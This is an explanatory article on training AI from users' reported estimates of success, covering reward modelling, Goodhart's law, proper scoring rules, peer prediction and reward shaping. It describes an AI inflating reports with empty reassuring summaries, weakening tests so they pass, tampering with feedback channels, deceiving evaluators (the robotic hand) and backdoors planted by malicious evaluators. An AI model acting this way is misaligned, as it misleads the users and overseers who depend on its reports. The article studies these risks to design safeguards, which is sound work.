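# Training an AI on a person's reported estimates of how well things will turn out, and keeping those reports honest

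## Why an AI would learn from a user's estimates

Learning from reported estimates means training an AI on a user's own judgement of how a task is going. While the work is under way, the user reports a number, such as a 40% chance of finishing on time, and the training procedure treats a rise in that number as a sign that the AI did something useful. Users can report an estimate at any moment and for almost any task, long before anyone knows the outcome. But an AI can also raise the number without improving the actual chances, since a user who has just read a reassuring account of the day's work may report better odds when nothing has changed.

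Developers turn to estimates because training on results is often impractical. Computer games have scores and chess matches have winners, but most work has neither. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan written largely at the AI company DeepMind, starts from this contrast. For tasks such as software engineering or running a business, the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. That person usually cannot write it out in full, because much of their understanding of it is implicit. Waiting for the result is also difficult. Some effects arrive long after the decision that caused them, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. The result may also be a single success or failure after thousands of actions, with nothing to show which of them mattered. Researchers call this the credit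 assignment problem. If a user gives an estimate every hour, the effect of a good or bad move shows up in the estimates soon after the AI makes it.

### Policy, reward and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives scores and adjusts its behaviour to score better. The system's rule for acting is called its policy. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state of the world, and training changes those probabilities.

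Reward and value are easy to confuse. Reward scores a single step, while value is the total reward that the system can expect from a situation onward. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, illustrate the difference with a small grid on which every step costs 0.04 and the exits pay +1 or −1. Five steps followed by the good exit bring in 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.80, so the starting square has a high value although each of those steps, taken alone, looks like a loss. In symbols, the value of a state *s* under a policy π is

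V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Now take a yes-or-no task with a reward of 1 for success at the end, 0 for failure, nothing on the way and no discounting (γ = 1). The whole sum reduces to the probability of success. A stated probability can therefore do the work of a value: it is an estimate of everything still to come, compressed into one number.

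The training signal is the number that training pushes a policy to increase. It is a proxy when it stands in for something else that people care about. A user's report is a proxy for the true value, which is how good the situation really is by the user's own standards, given the facts.

Asking the user makes most sense when judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this is true of many tasks, and they support the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Similarly, a user could train an AI to do tasks that the user can judge but cannot do.

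The analogy fits finished work better than work in progress. Anyone can inspect a proposed route because it is complete, but judging a half-repaired machine means forecasting whether the repair will hold, which may take as much expertise as making the repair. Leike and colleagues also observe that feedback in the form of values leaves the user to solve the credit assignment problem, which requires knowing roughly what good behaviour would look like. This burden is smaller if users are asked only how things would turn out if they carried on alone, because they have some experience of their own working habits.

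### A repair before a deadline

Suppose that a user is repairing a failing system. At the deadline the system either works or it doesn't, and until then nobody can be sure. Working alone, the user has a 0.30 chance of success and, being well informed, reports 0.30. An AI assistant has two actions available. "Repair" fixes a real fault, and lifts both the chance and the report to 0.45. "Reassure" produces a persuasive but empty progress summary. The user reads it, relaxes and stops looking for faults, so the true chance slips to 0.25 while the report climbs to 0.70. (The figures are invented.)

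| What the AI does | True chance of success | User's report | Report minus true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Repair | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Reassure | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

An AI that picks whichever action leads to the highest report will reassure the user. Over a hundred such deadlines, the user would succeed about 25 times with reassurance, compared with 45 with the repair and 30 with no AI. The AI therefore makes the user less likely to succeed while scoring highly on its training signal.

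The last column of the table shows the inflation, which is the amount by which a report exceeds the true value because of what the AI did. The report rose by 0.40, from 0.30 to 0.70, while the true chance fell by 0.05, so the inflation is 0.45. Someone who sees only the reports cannot calculate this. They see that one action added 0.15 and another added 0.40, but they can't tell from those figures that the larger increase came with no real improvement.

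### Goodhart's law

The trouble with "reassure" is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an older wording, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control, and the popular one, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the paper's example, exam marks normally go along with knowledge of the subject, but a student under enough pressure to score well may start cheating, which raises the mark without adding to the student's knowledge.

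When the law applies in reinforcement learning, optimizing the proxy typically improves the real objective up to a point, then makes it worse. The repair example follows this pattern if the AI happens to learn to repair before it learns to write a good summary. As it learns to repair, the report and the true chance rise together from 0.30 to 0.45. Later it finds that a well-written summary raises the report even more, and the report climbs to 0.70 while the true chance falls to 0.25. A developer who compared reports with outcomes during the early phase would have found perfect agreement, and might reasonably have decided to train harder.

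Karwowski and colleagues measured how common this pattern is. They built small simulated worlds (grids, branching trees, and environments with random transitions between states) and drew pairs of reward functions at random. For each pair, they treated one function as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimised policies for each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. They measured damage as the true return at full pressure minus the best true return reached along the way, which in the repair example is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20. Across experiments that yielded 30,400 data points, they found such a drop in 19.3% of cases.

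Such a drop occurred about one time in five, which is often enough to worry about, but an imperfect proxy does not always cause one. This rate is weak evidence about human reports, because no people took part and the proxies were random blends. A random reward function also stays fixed while the agent learns, whereas a user reads what the AI writes and forms beliefs from it. The AI's actions can therefore change the user's estimate as well as the situation being estimated.

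### Four ways a report can be wrong

A report may also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The reason matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

A user can report an estimate honestly and still be wrong. They may have overlooked a second fault, or may be poor at turning a vague impression into a number. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of training methods that rely on human judgement, lists haste, fatigue and inattention among the causes of such errors. More time does not always help. In one study the survey cites, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit. The survey also warns that people's numerical scores are often poorly calibrated, that different people use the scale differently,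 and that the order in which examples appear affects the scores.

A user can also deliberately report an estimate they don't believe. The user in the example might claim 0.60 to impress a manager, or 0.10 so that the assistant keeps working on the problem. Casper and colleagues consider a more hostile case, in which a malicious evaluator plants a hidden trigger in the trained system by favouring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. They add that nobody yet knew how feasible such attacks were.

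When the AI has shifted a user's belief, the user still reports it sincerely. "Reassure" is an example of this. The AI can do this without planning to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned approval before. Casper and colleagues describe trainers who watched flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene and believed they had taught a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand had learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on the screen.

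Tampering with the channel changes the number on its way to the training procedure without changing what the user believes. Leike and colleagues write that an agent could interfere with the feedback itself, the observations used to compute the score, the program that computes it, or the memory that stores it. As an example, they mention that the video game *Super Mario World* lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. In 2018 they considered the existing examples somewhat contrived.

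The table gives numbers for each kind in the repair task. The AI has "reassured" the user only in the third row; in the other rows, the true chance is still the original 0.30.

| Kind of wrong report | True chance | What the user believes | Recorded report | A safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Practice at estimating, with feedback from past results |
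| Deliberate misreporting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Payments that make honesty the best strategy |
| Belief shifted by the AI | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Limits on what the AI may do, or judges whom it cannot influence |
| Tampered channel | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | Secure software and hardware |

Paying users for honest reports doesn't close the gap in the third row, because the reassured user believes the 0.70 they report. Securing the channel doesn't help either, since it only ensures that the 0.70 arrives unaltered. Comparing reports with results at the deadline would expose a persistent gap of any of the four kinds, but only after enough deadlines have passed, and the reports were meant to avoid waiting for late results.

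Predicting the reports more accurately does not solve the problem of persuasion either. Leike and colleagues distinguish "reward gaming", where an agent exploits a mistake in the scoring, from "reward tampering", where it interferes with the scoring process. They suggest that a more accurate score can in principle solve reward gaming, while reward tampering may require stronger protection of the scoring process and the feedback. Persuasion does not fit neatly into either category. Suppose that a developer trains a model to predict this user's reports, and it learns to do so perfectly. It will assign 0.70 to "reassure" and 0.45 to "repair" every time. More data of the same sort would not correct these scores, because the fault is in the reports the model learned from.

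### Where the idea comes from

Casper and colleagues trace training on human judgement to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from how they behave. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors with popularising the form now in use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's evaluations of a system's outputs, fit a reward model (a second program that imitates those evaluations), and then train the system to get high scores from the reward model. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way of adapting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, before release. The evaluations are most often comparisons between two outputs, but Leike and colleagues, who proposed extending reward modelling to much harder tasks, listed scores and statements of value among the forms researchers had already tried.

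Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed in March 2021 to steer an AI using a user's reported chances of success. Byrnes explains the proposal in plain language in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an essay that he labels "Confidence level: Low" and that includes Kosoy's replies. In his version, the user regularly fills in a chart of how likely she is to have succeeded, failed or still be working after an hour, eight hours and a month if the AI gives no further help. From these charts, and from watching her, the AI learns which actions tend to leave her more optimistic. Kosoy's proposal keeps the AI close to what the user might have done unaided, rather than letting it take whichever action leaves her most optimistic, because she could have badly misjudged that action.

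The scheme still depends on how accurate the user's estimates are. If she puts the chance of avoiding failure in the next hour at 99%, the AI can conclude that her own way of working leads to disaster within that hour no more than 1% of the time. Byrnes notes that this follows only if she is well calibrated about such disasters, so that things she calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time.

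## Asking for an estimate and getting an honest answer

The question "Will this succeed?" doesn't specify what counts as success, when it must happen, what information the estimate should be based on, or who will do the work. A user can answer sincerely and still mislead the AI if the two interpret the question differently. Even when the question is clear, the user needs a reason to answer truthfully. Economists and statisticians have designed payments that provide one under certain conditions.

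### Wording the question

The question has to name an event that anyone could check. In the repair example, "the system works" might mean that it passes its automated tests, or that it runs for a day without crashing. The choice between these matters more when an AI is helping, because an AI can make tests pass by weakening them. The question also needs a date, because a user with a 0.30 chance of finishing by tonight's deadline might have a 0.80 chance of finishing by the end of the week.

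Answers should be numbers, because "likely" means different things to different people. One of the main concerns in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a paper on consulting experts about public policy, is that words alone don't describe uncertainty adequately.

The right answer also depends on the information behind it. The user reports 0.30 before reading the AI's reassuring summary and 0.70 afterwards, and both reports are honest. A developer could ask for the estimate before the user sees the summary, or ask for one based only on the test logs, though people find it hard to set aside something they have just read. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) describes what a person needs to know before a researcher can judge their answer. In its example, someone booking a flight with an AI's help first learns which choices are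 available, how each will be scored, and how the data behind the decision are generated. Without these details, the person may be answering a different question from the one the researcher had in mind, so an answer that looks like a mistake may be sensible.

The wording must also settle who acts from now on. Suppose the user in the repair example knows everything about the task and about the AI's two actions, and the AI has not yet done anything. The right answer still varies:

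| What the user assumes about the rest of the task | Right answer |
|---|---|
| I carry on alone | 0.30 |
| The AI makes the repair, then I carry on alone | 0.45 |
| The AI reassures me, then I carry on alone | 0.25 |
| The AI picks one of its two actions by a coin toss | 0.35 |

If the question asks how well the user would do without further help from the AI, the change in the answer shows what the AI contributed. The estimate rises by 0.15, from 0.30 before the repair to 0.45 after it. If the question includes the AI's future help, a user who expects the repair answers 0.45 both before and after it, so the estimate doesn't change even though the AI did something useful. Anything that makes the AI look more capable could also raise this estimate, whether or not it has helped, because the user would expect the two of them to achieve more together.

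### What the AI's options mean to the user

When a user estimates the chance of success "if the AI makes the repair", that condition is also ambiguous, because the AI may have looked at the system first, and its choice would then be a clue about the fault.

Suppose that the fault is equally likely to be easy or hard. Working alone, the user has a 0.40 chance of success if the fault is easy and 0.20 if it is hard, which averages to 0.30. The AI's repair raises these chances to 0.60 and 0.30, which average to 0.45. The AI might run one of two programs. One always makes the repair, so the chance of success is 0.45. The other reads the logs and makes the repair only if the fault is easy, so the chance of success is the average of 0.60 and 0.20, or 0.40. Under this selective program, a user who hears that the AI is making the repair can infer that the fault is easy, and should report 0.60. A developer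 who judged the selective program by that 0.60 would prefer it to the program that always repairs, although the selective program succeeds less often overall.

Kosoy's solution is to treat the choice of program as the user's own action. The user imagines selecting the AI's policy, and everything the AI later sees and does is part of the outcome. The user's beliefs then take the form

σ : Π → Δ((A × O)^ω)

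where Π is the set of policies the AI could run, A its possible actions, O its possible observations, and (A × O)^ω the set of endless sequences of actions and observations. The symbol Δ stands for probability distributions, so σ gives, for each policy, the probabilities of everything that might follow from running it. In the example, the user would compare 0.45 with 0.40 and choose the program that always repairs.

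The AI has to plan one action at a time, so Kosoy translates these beliefs into a model it can use. An imaginary opponent called Murphy guesses the AI's policy in advance, and the world behaves as the user believes it would under the guessed policy. If the AI ever departs from that policy, it enters Nirvana, an imaginary state of maximal reward. The AI plans for the worst case, in which Murphy guesses correctly, because a wrong guess risks sending the AI to Nirvana. The AI therefore evaluates each policy by what the user thinks would happen under it. Kosoy was unsure about the Nirvana device and was interested in replacing it.

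This account makes the question precise, but answering it requires detailed beliefs about what would follow from running one program rather than another. Few people have such beliefs, and an AI has far more possible policies than anyone could consider. To estimate how things would go without further help, as in Kosoy's timeline report, the user needs only beliefs about their own work.

### Turning a value into a probability

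Many tasks can end in partial success. The user might get the system running with some features switched off, which is better than failure but worse than a full repair. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the timeline scheme as relying on the human as "an oracle for expected utility", and a human in that role needs to put a number on partial success.

The standard gamble measures how much a user values an outcome, such as a partial repair, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. The user imagines choosing between the partial repair for certain and a gamble that gives the full repair with probability *p* and total failure otherwise. At *p* = 0.95 most people would take the gamble, and at *p* = 0.05 most would take the partial repair. Somewhere in between, the user is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.6, the partial repair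 is worth 0.6, because the expected value of the gamble is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Values on this scale can be averaged, weighted by probability. If the user expects a full repair with probability 0.30, a partial one (worth 0.6) with probability 0.40 and failure with probability 0.30, the situation is worth 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.54. The user should be just as happy with it as with a 54% chance of a full repair and a 46% chance of failure. A developer can then use the same kind of number for tasks with many outcomes as for those that either succeed or fail.

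The method assumes that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Many people give extra weight to certainty, so they demand better odds before giving up the sure thing, which makes the stated value too high. The answer is also hard to check. If someone could deliver the outcomes, a random draw would make honesty the best strategy. The user would name the indifference point, and a machine would draw a percentage. If the drawn odds were at least as good as the named point, the user would get the gamble at those odds. Otherwise, they would get the sure thing. But nobody can promise a user a partial repair or impose a total failure to settle a bet. The 0.6 therefore only describes the user's preferences, and nothing that happens at the deadline can confirm or refute it.

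### Proper scoring rules

Probabilities of observable events are easier to check. A scoring rule is a formula that pays or penalises a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the standard definition. Let S(*p*, *q*) be the average score from reporting *p* when the forecaster believes *q*. The rule is proper if

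S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for all *p* and *q*

and strictly proper if any report other than *q* does worse. The distinction matters because a flat payment is technically proper. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of paying an expert $5 whatever happens, which never punishes honesty and never rewards it either.

The Brier score is the best-known strictly proper rule. In its simplest form it is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Take a user who believes the chance of success is 0.7:

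- Reporting 0.7 costs 0.3² = 0.09 after a success and 0.7² = 0.49 after a failure. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9 costs 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

For any belief *q* and report *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on the report. The second term falls to zero when the user reports their belief. In the example, the second term is 0.2² = 0.04, the difference between 0.25 and 0.21.

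Some penalties that look reasonable reward dishonest reports. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and result, rather than its square, the same user expects to lose 0.42 by honestly reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so they do best by claiming certainty. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* makes the more general point that an answer's meaning comes from the scoring rule. Under the absolute difference, a report of 1 means only that the user thinks success is more likely than failure.

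A theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, which Oesterheld and colleagues restate, shows that every strictly proper rule corresponds to a bowl-shaped curve. Choosing a report amounts to choosing a tangent line to that curve, and the tangent's height at the forecaster's true belief is their expected score. A tangent to a bowl lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster does best with the tangent at their true belief. For example, with the Brier penalty written as a negative score, the curve is −*q*(1 − *q*). A forecaster whose true belief is 0.7 expects a score of −0.21 if they report 0.7, but −0.25 if they report 0.9, because the tangent at 0.9 has a height of −0.25 at 0.7.

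Scoring reports by squared error makes honesty optimal, but it penalizes small lies very little. A report that is 0.05 away from the user's actual estimate lowers the expected score by 0.0025, which few people would notice. Proper scoring therefore removes a reason to exaggerate, but it gives the user little reason to refine 0.65 into 0.70 unless the payments are large.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to answer truthfully about what they know, points out that proper scoring rules take the true outcome of the event as an input. A developer can therefore score "the system will be running at midnight" but not "the new design is easier to maintain", unless someone turns the second claim into an event with a date.

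### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

Even when an estimate is about an event with a set date, nobody may ever be able to test it. Suppose the user estimates the chance of success for each of the AI's options, and the AI takes the option with the highest estimate. Nobody finds out what would have happened under the other options, so nobody can score the estimates for them.

Scoring only the estimate for the chosen action gives the user a reason to lie. In the repair example, the honest estimates are 0.45 with the repair and 0.30 without it. If the user reports both, the AI makes the repair, and the user's expected Brier penalty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. If the user claims that the repair would lower the chance of success to 0.20, the AI does nothing, and the expected penalty is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The lie lowers the penalty because the outcome is easier to predict without the repair.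 *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the same incentive under the logarithmic score, where an AI adviser gains by steering its client towards the option with less variable results. A user who wants the repair to succeed is unlikely to lie for a slightly better score, but a paid evaluator with no stake in the system might.

Chen and colleagues describe an expert who corrects an earlier forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The earlier forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance, and is paid for improving the forecast for whichever option the company picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, whose forecast the expert hasn't changed, so the expected payment is zero. If the expert lies and says wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and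 the expert earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm had earlier shown that no rule that always picks a definite action can make honesty strictly best for a single expert. Chen and colleagues found that to make honesty strictly best in a market with several experts, the company must give every action some chance of being taken, whatever the experts forecast. With a single expert, it must do this for almost all forecasts. The company then divides the ordinary score by the probability of the action it took. An action with a 10% chance is scored a tenth as often, but each score counts ten times as much, so on average every forecast counts equally. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones carry more weight, students have no reason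 to neglect any.

In the repair example, the AI could take the user's preferred option 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. The honest user's expected penalty becomes

0.9 × (0.2475 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.21 / 0.1) = 0.4575

and the two probabilities cancel. Steering the AI no longer helps, because the total is the same whichever option it favours. Claiming 0.20 for the repair adds (0.45 − 0.20)² = 0.0625 to the penalty and gains nothing.

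Choosing actions at random lowers the chance of success. With a 10% chance of leaving the user alone, it falls from 0.45 to 0.435. Making the unwanted action rarer reduces this loss but makes the penalties more extreme. If the AI leaves the user alone only one time in a hundred, a user who gave an estimate of 0.30 for that case and then succeeds gets a penalty of 49 instead of the ordinary 0.49. Some actions are too harmful to take even once in a thousand tries, so the method can't score forecasts about them in a way that rewards honesty.

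Two alternatives avoid the randomness. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can ask a single expert to recommend an action, and set the payment so that the expert does best by recommending the action the decision-maker would want. A user who already wants the repair to succeed may need no payment, but this method produces a recommendation rather than a probability. *Joint Scoring Rules* has two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss, and the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster understates how well the best action would turn out, a rival can describe it truthfully, get it chosen and win. This makes forecasts honest for the chosen action, but it requires at least two well-informed forecasters, and the repair has only one user.

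### Users who care what the AI does next

So far the user has cared only about the score. Real users also want things from the AI, and their reports influence what it does.

Suppose the AI keeps helping as long as the report is below 0.60. A user who believes the chance is 0.70 can report 0.59, which raises their expected Brier penalty by 0.11² = 0.0121. If the developer charges $100 for each unit of Brier penalty, the lie costs $1.21 on average, and an afternoon of help is probably worth more than that. Charging $10,000 a unit would raise the cost to $121, but the user would then be taking a large gamble every time they gave an estimate.

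Craig Boutilier studied experts with this kind of stake in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). In Chen and colleagues' summary of the remedy, the decision-maker compensates the expert for whatever they lose when an action they like less goes ahead. The expert is then indifferent between the actions and free to be honest. For the repair, the developer would have to pay the user the value of the lost help. Unless someone already knows that value, the user has a reason to exaggerate it too.

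Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study reports that are graded with a proper scoring rule and also used to decide whether to approve something, with the oversight of AI agents as one application. They show that these two incentives always conflict when a decision-maker could sort the good cases from the bad perfectly, because the approval rule that would serve everyone best is never linear in the report, and any nonlinear rule prevents honest reporting. They propose predicting the exaggeration and setting the approval threshold to account for it.

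For example, a manager wants to release spare equipment only for repairs with at least a 0.60 chance of success, and each user values the equipment as much as avoiding 0.04 of Brier penalty. Exaggerating by 0.20 adds 0.20² = 0.04 to a user's expected penalty, so the manager releases equipment only for reports of at least 0.80. Users with a belief of 0.60 or above will report enough to get the equipment, while anyone below 0.60 would lose more than the equipment is worth to them. The equipment goes to the right people, but everyone with a belief between 0.60 and 0.80 reports exactly 0.80. That is good enough for a yes-or-no decision, but an AI trained on those reports would learn from figures that are wrong by up to 0.20.

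### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A report can also affect whether the predicted event happens. Early work on scoring assumed that it could not. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. When this assumption fails, researchers call the prediction performative.

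The example in Oesterheld and colleagues is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers act on the prediction, so if the AI announces a probability *p*, the real probability becomes

f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Three announcements, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are accurate once readers have reacted to them. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty. A strictly proper scoring rule does not lead the AI to announce any of them. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. The AI gets the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, by announcing that a bank run is certain, which raises the real probability of one to 0.946.

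Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast's influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring report short of complete certainty is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score, errors above 5–10% were common. They also show that the error shrinks as the forecast's influence weakens. When a forecast has limited influence on a yes-or-no event, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to honesty as desired. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes, as in a chart that divides the future into success, failure and still working. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that also includes audits.

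How much this matters for a user depends on how strongly the AI reacts to the reports. Suppose that a lower report brings more help, so that the real chance of success is 0.60 − 0.50*p*, where *p* is the report. The honest report is 0.40. The best-scoring report is 0.425, which leaves a real chance of 0.3875 and lowers the user's expected Brier penalty by about 0.001. No user would work that out for so small a gain. The incentive is more worrying for a capable AI forecaster that training has pushed to find every available gain.

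If the developer asks the person how the task would go without further help from the AI, the person's report can't change the answer by attracting more help. But the developer can observe that outcome only if the AI stops helping. To score the report, the developer therefore has to withhold help at random in some sessions, as in the scheme of Chen and colleagues.

### Questions that never resolve

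Some questions, such as whether a repaired system is well designed, have no outcome to wait for. For these, peer methods score a person's answer against other people's answers.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed one such method, peer prediction, in 2005. Suppose two engineers inspect the repaired system separately. Before they look, everyone agrees that it is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that an inspector gets the right impression 80% of the time. The probability that the other engineer has a good impression is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for an engineer who has a good impression, and 0.32 for one who has a bad impression. Each engineer reports only "good" or "bad". The organiser converts the report into a forecast of 0.68 or 0.32 that the other engineer will say "good", and scores that forecast with the Brier penalty. If the other engineer is honest, an engineer with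 a good impression expects a penalty of 0.2176 for reporting it truthfully and 0.3472 for lying.

The organiser has to know the engineers' starting probabilities, and each engineer has to expect the other to be honest. If both always say "good", each receives a penalty of only (1 − 0.68)² = 0.1024, less than half the penalty for honest reporting. They don't need to conspire, since an engineer who expects the other to say "good" does best by saying it too.

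The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require the organiser to know the starting probabilities. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For a given answer, this part of the score is

log(actual share / average predicted share)

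where the average is a geometric mean. If 60% say "sound" and the average prediction was 45%, each of them scores log(0.60 / 0.45) ≈ 0.29 using natural logarithms. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the system sound will expect more people to find it sound than someone who finds it unsound will. Each should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their own opinion is, which makes that opinion the best one to report. The argument assumes that respondents started from the same beliefs, updated them correctly, and are numerous enough that one answer makes little difference. MIT's project page, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists applications to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, all questions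 that an organiser can put to many people. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the method on large groups in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. Only the user with the failing system knows how their own work is going, so a developer could not easily gather such a group for each report.

### Honest reports of a changed belief

Even with a clear question, a quick result and a single user who wants nothing but a good score, proper scoring only gets the user to report what they believe. The reassured user therefore still reports 0.70. Since the true chance is 0.25, their expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.49 = 0.39. A report of 0.25 would have lowered it to 0.1875, but the user has no reason to give that report unless they learn from repeated penalties to distrust such summaries.

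The payment works the same way when the AI has improved the user's beliefs. If the AI shows the user a log proving that the fault is an easy one, the user's chance of succeeding alone, given the new information, rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the payment rewards the user for reporting 0.40. The scoring rule can't distinguish this change from the one that the empty summary produced. Comparing the user's answer with other people's may not distinguish them either. If every engineer reads the same persuasive summary, they will tend to agree, and a peer method will reward them for it.

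## Turning reports into a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but a person's report is a value, meaning an estimate of how well things will eventually turn out. It would therefore be a mistake to use each step's report as the reward and train the AI to maximise the total. Even if every report were accurate, adding up ten reports of 0.60 would count the same hoped-for success ten times.

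### Adding up reports rewards stalling

Suppose the user's first report is 0.30. One AI raises the report to 0.60 and keeps it there for ten steps without finishing the job. Another raises it to 0.60 at the first step and finishes the job at the second, when the user reports 1.0 and the session ends.

| What the AI does | Sum of the reports | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the user at 0.60 for ten steps | 6.0 | 0.3 |
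| Finishes the job at step two | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Summing the reports rewards stalling, because there are no more reports once the job is finished. The developer could add 1.0 for each of the eight remaining steps, raising the second total to 9.6, but the sum would still depend on how long each report lasts. If an AI left the user's report at 0.30 for six steps and then finished the job, its reward would total 6 × 0.30 + 4 × 1.0 = 5.8, which is less than the 6.0 for never finishing.

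Paying only the change since the start gives 0.7 to both AIs that finish and 0.3 to the one that stalls. The developer can pay it step by step, because the reports in between cancel:

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

A fall in the report has to reduce the AI's reward by as much as an equal rise would increase it. Otherwise the AI could repeatedly let the report fall from 0.45 to 0.30 and earn 0.15 for bringing it back up. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 with an agent that steered a simulated bicycle. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026) that the agent earned rewards for getting closer to its destination rather than for reaching it, and it learned to circle the destination indefinitely.

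Paying for changes does nothing about inflation, however. The AI still earns more by reassuring the user (0.40) than by making the repair (0.15).

### Making inflation cancel out

Developers often add extra rewards to guide an AI before the real reward arrives, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the extra rewards, and found a form that is safe. The developer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

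F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Adding this reward never changes which policy is best.

The user's report can serve as the potential, if the state includes what the user believes. The developer then pays for changes in the report as before, but also pays the real outcome at the deadline (1 for success, 0 for failure) and sets the final potential to zero. Setting it to zero means that the AI has to pay back the user's last report. Without discounting, the repair example comes out as follows:

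| What the AI does | Payment when the report changes | Average payment at the deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | 0 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 0.15 | 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 | 0.15 |
| Reassure | 0.40 | 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45 | −0.05 |

Each total equals the change in the true chance of success. "Reassure" earns 0.40 at first but loses 0.45, the amount of inflation, at the deadline. The same would happen with any other series of reports, because every report after the first cancels out. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy look best, unless the developer can rely on further assumptions about the task.

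The γ in the formula matters if the AI discounts later rewards. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, and the reward at the deadline comes nine steps after the summary, so it counts for only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 of its full amount. If the developer left γ out of the formula and rewarded the plain change in the report, "reassure" would be worth 0.40 − 0.39 × 0.45 ≈ 0.22 and "repair" only 0.15. With γ included, an AI that holds the report at 0.70 loses 0.07 at every step, and "repair" is again worth more than "reassure".

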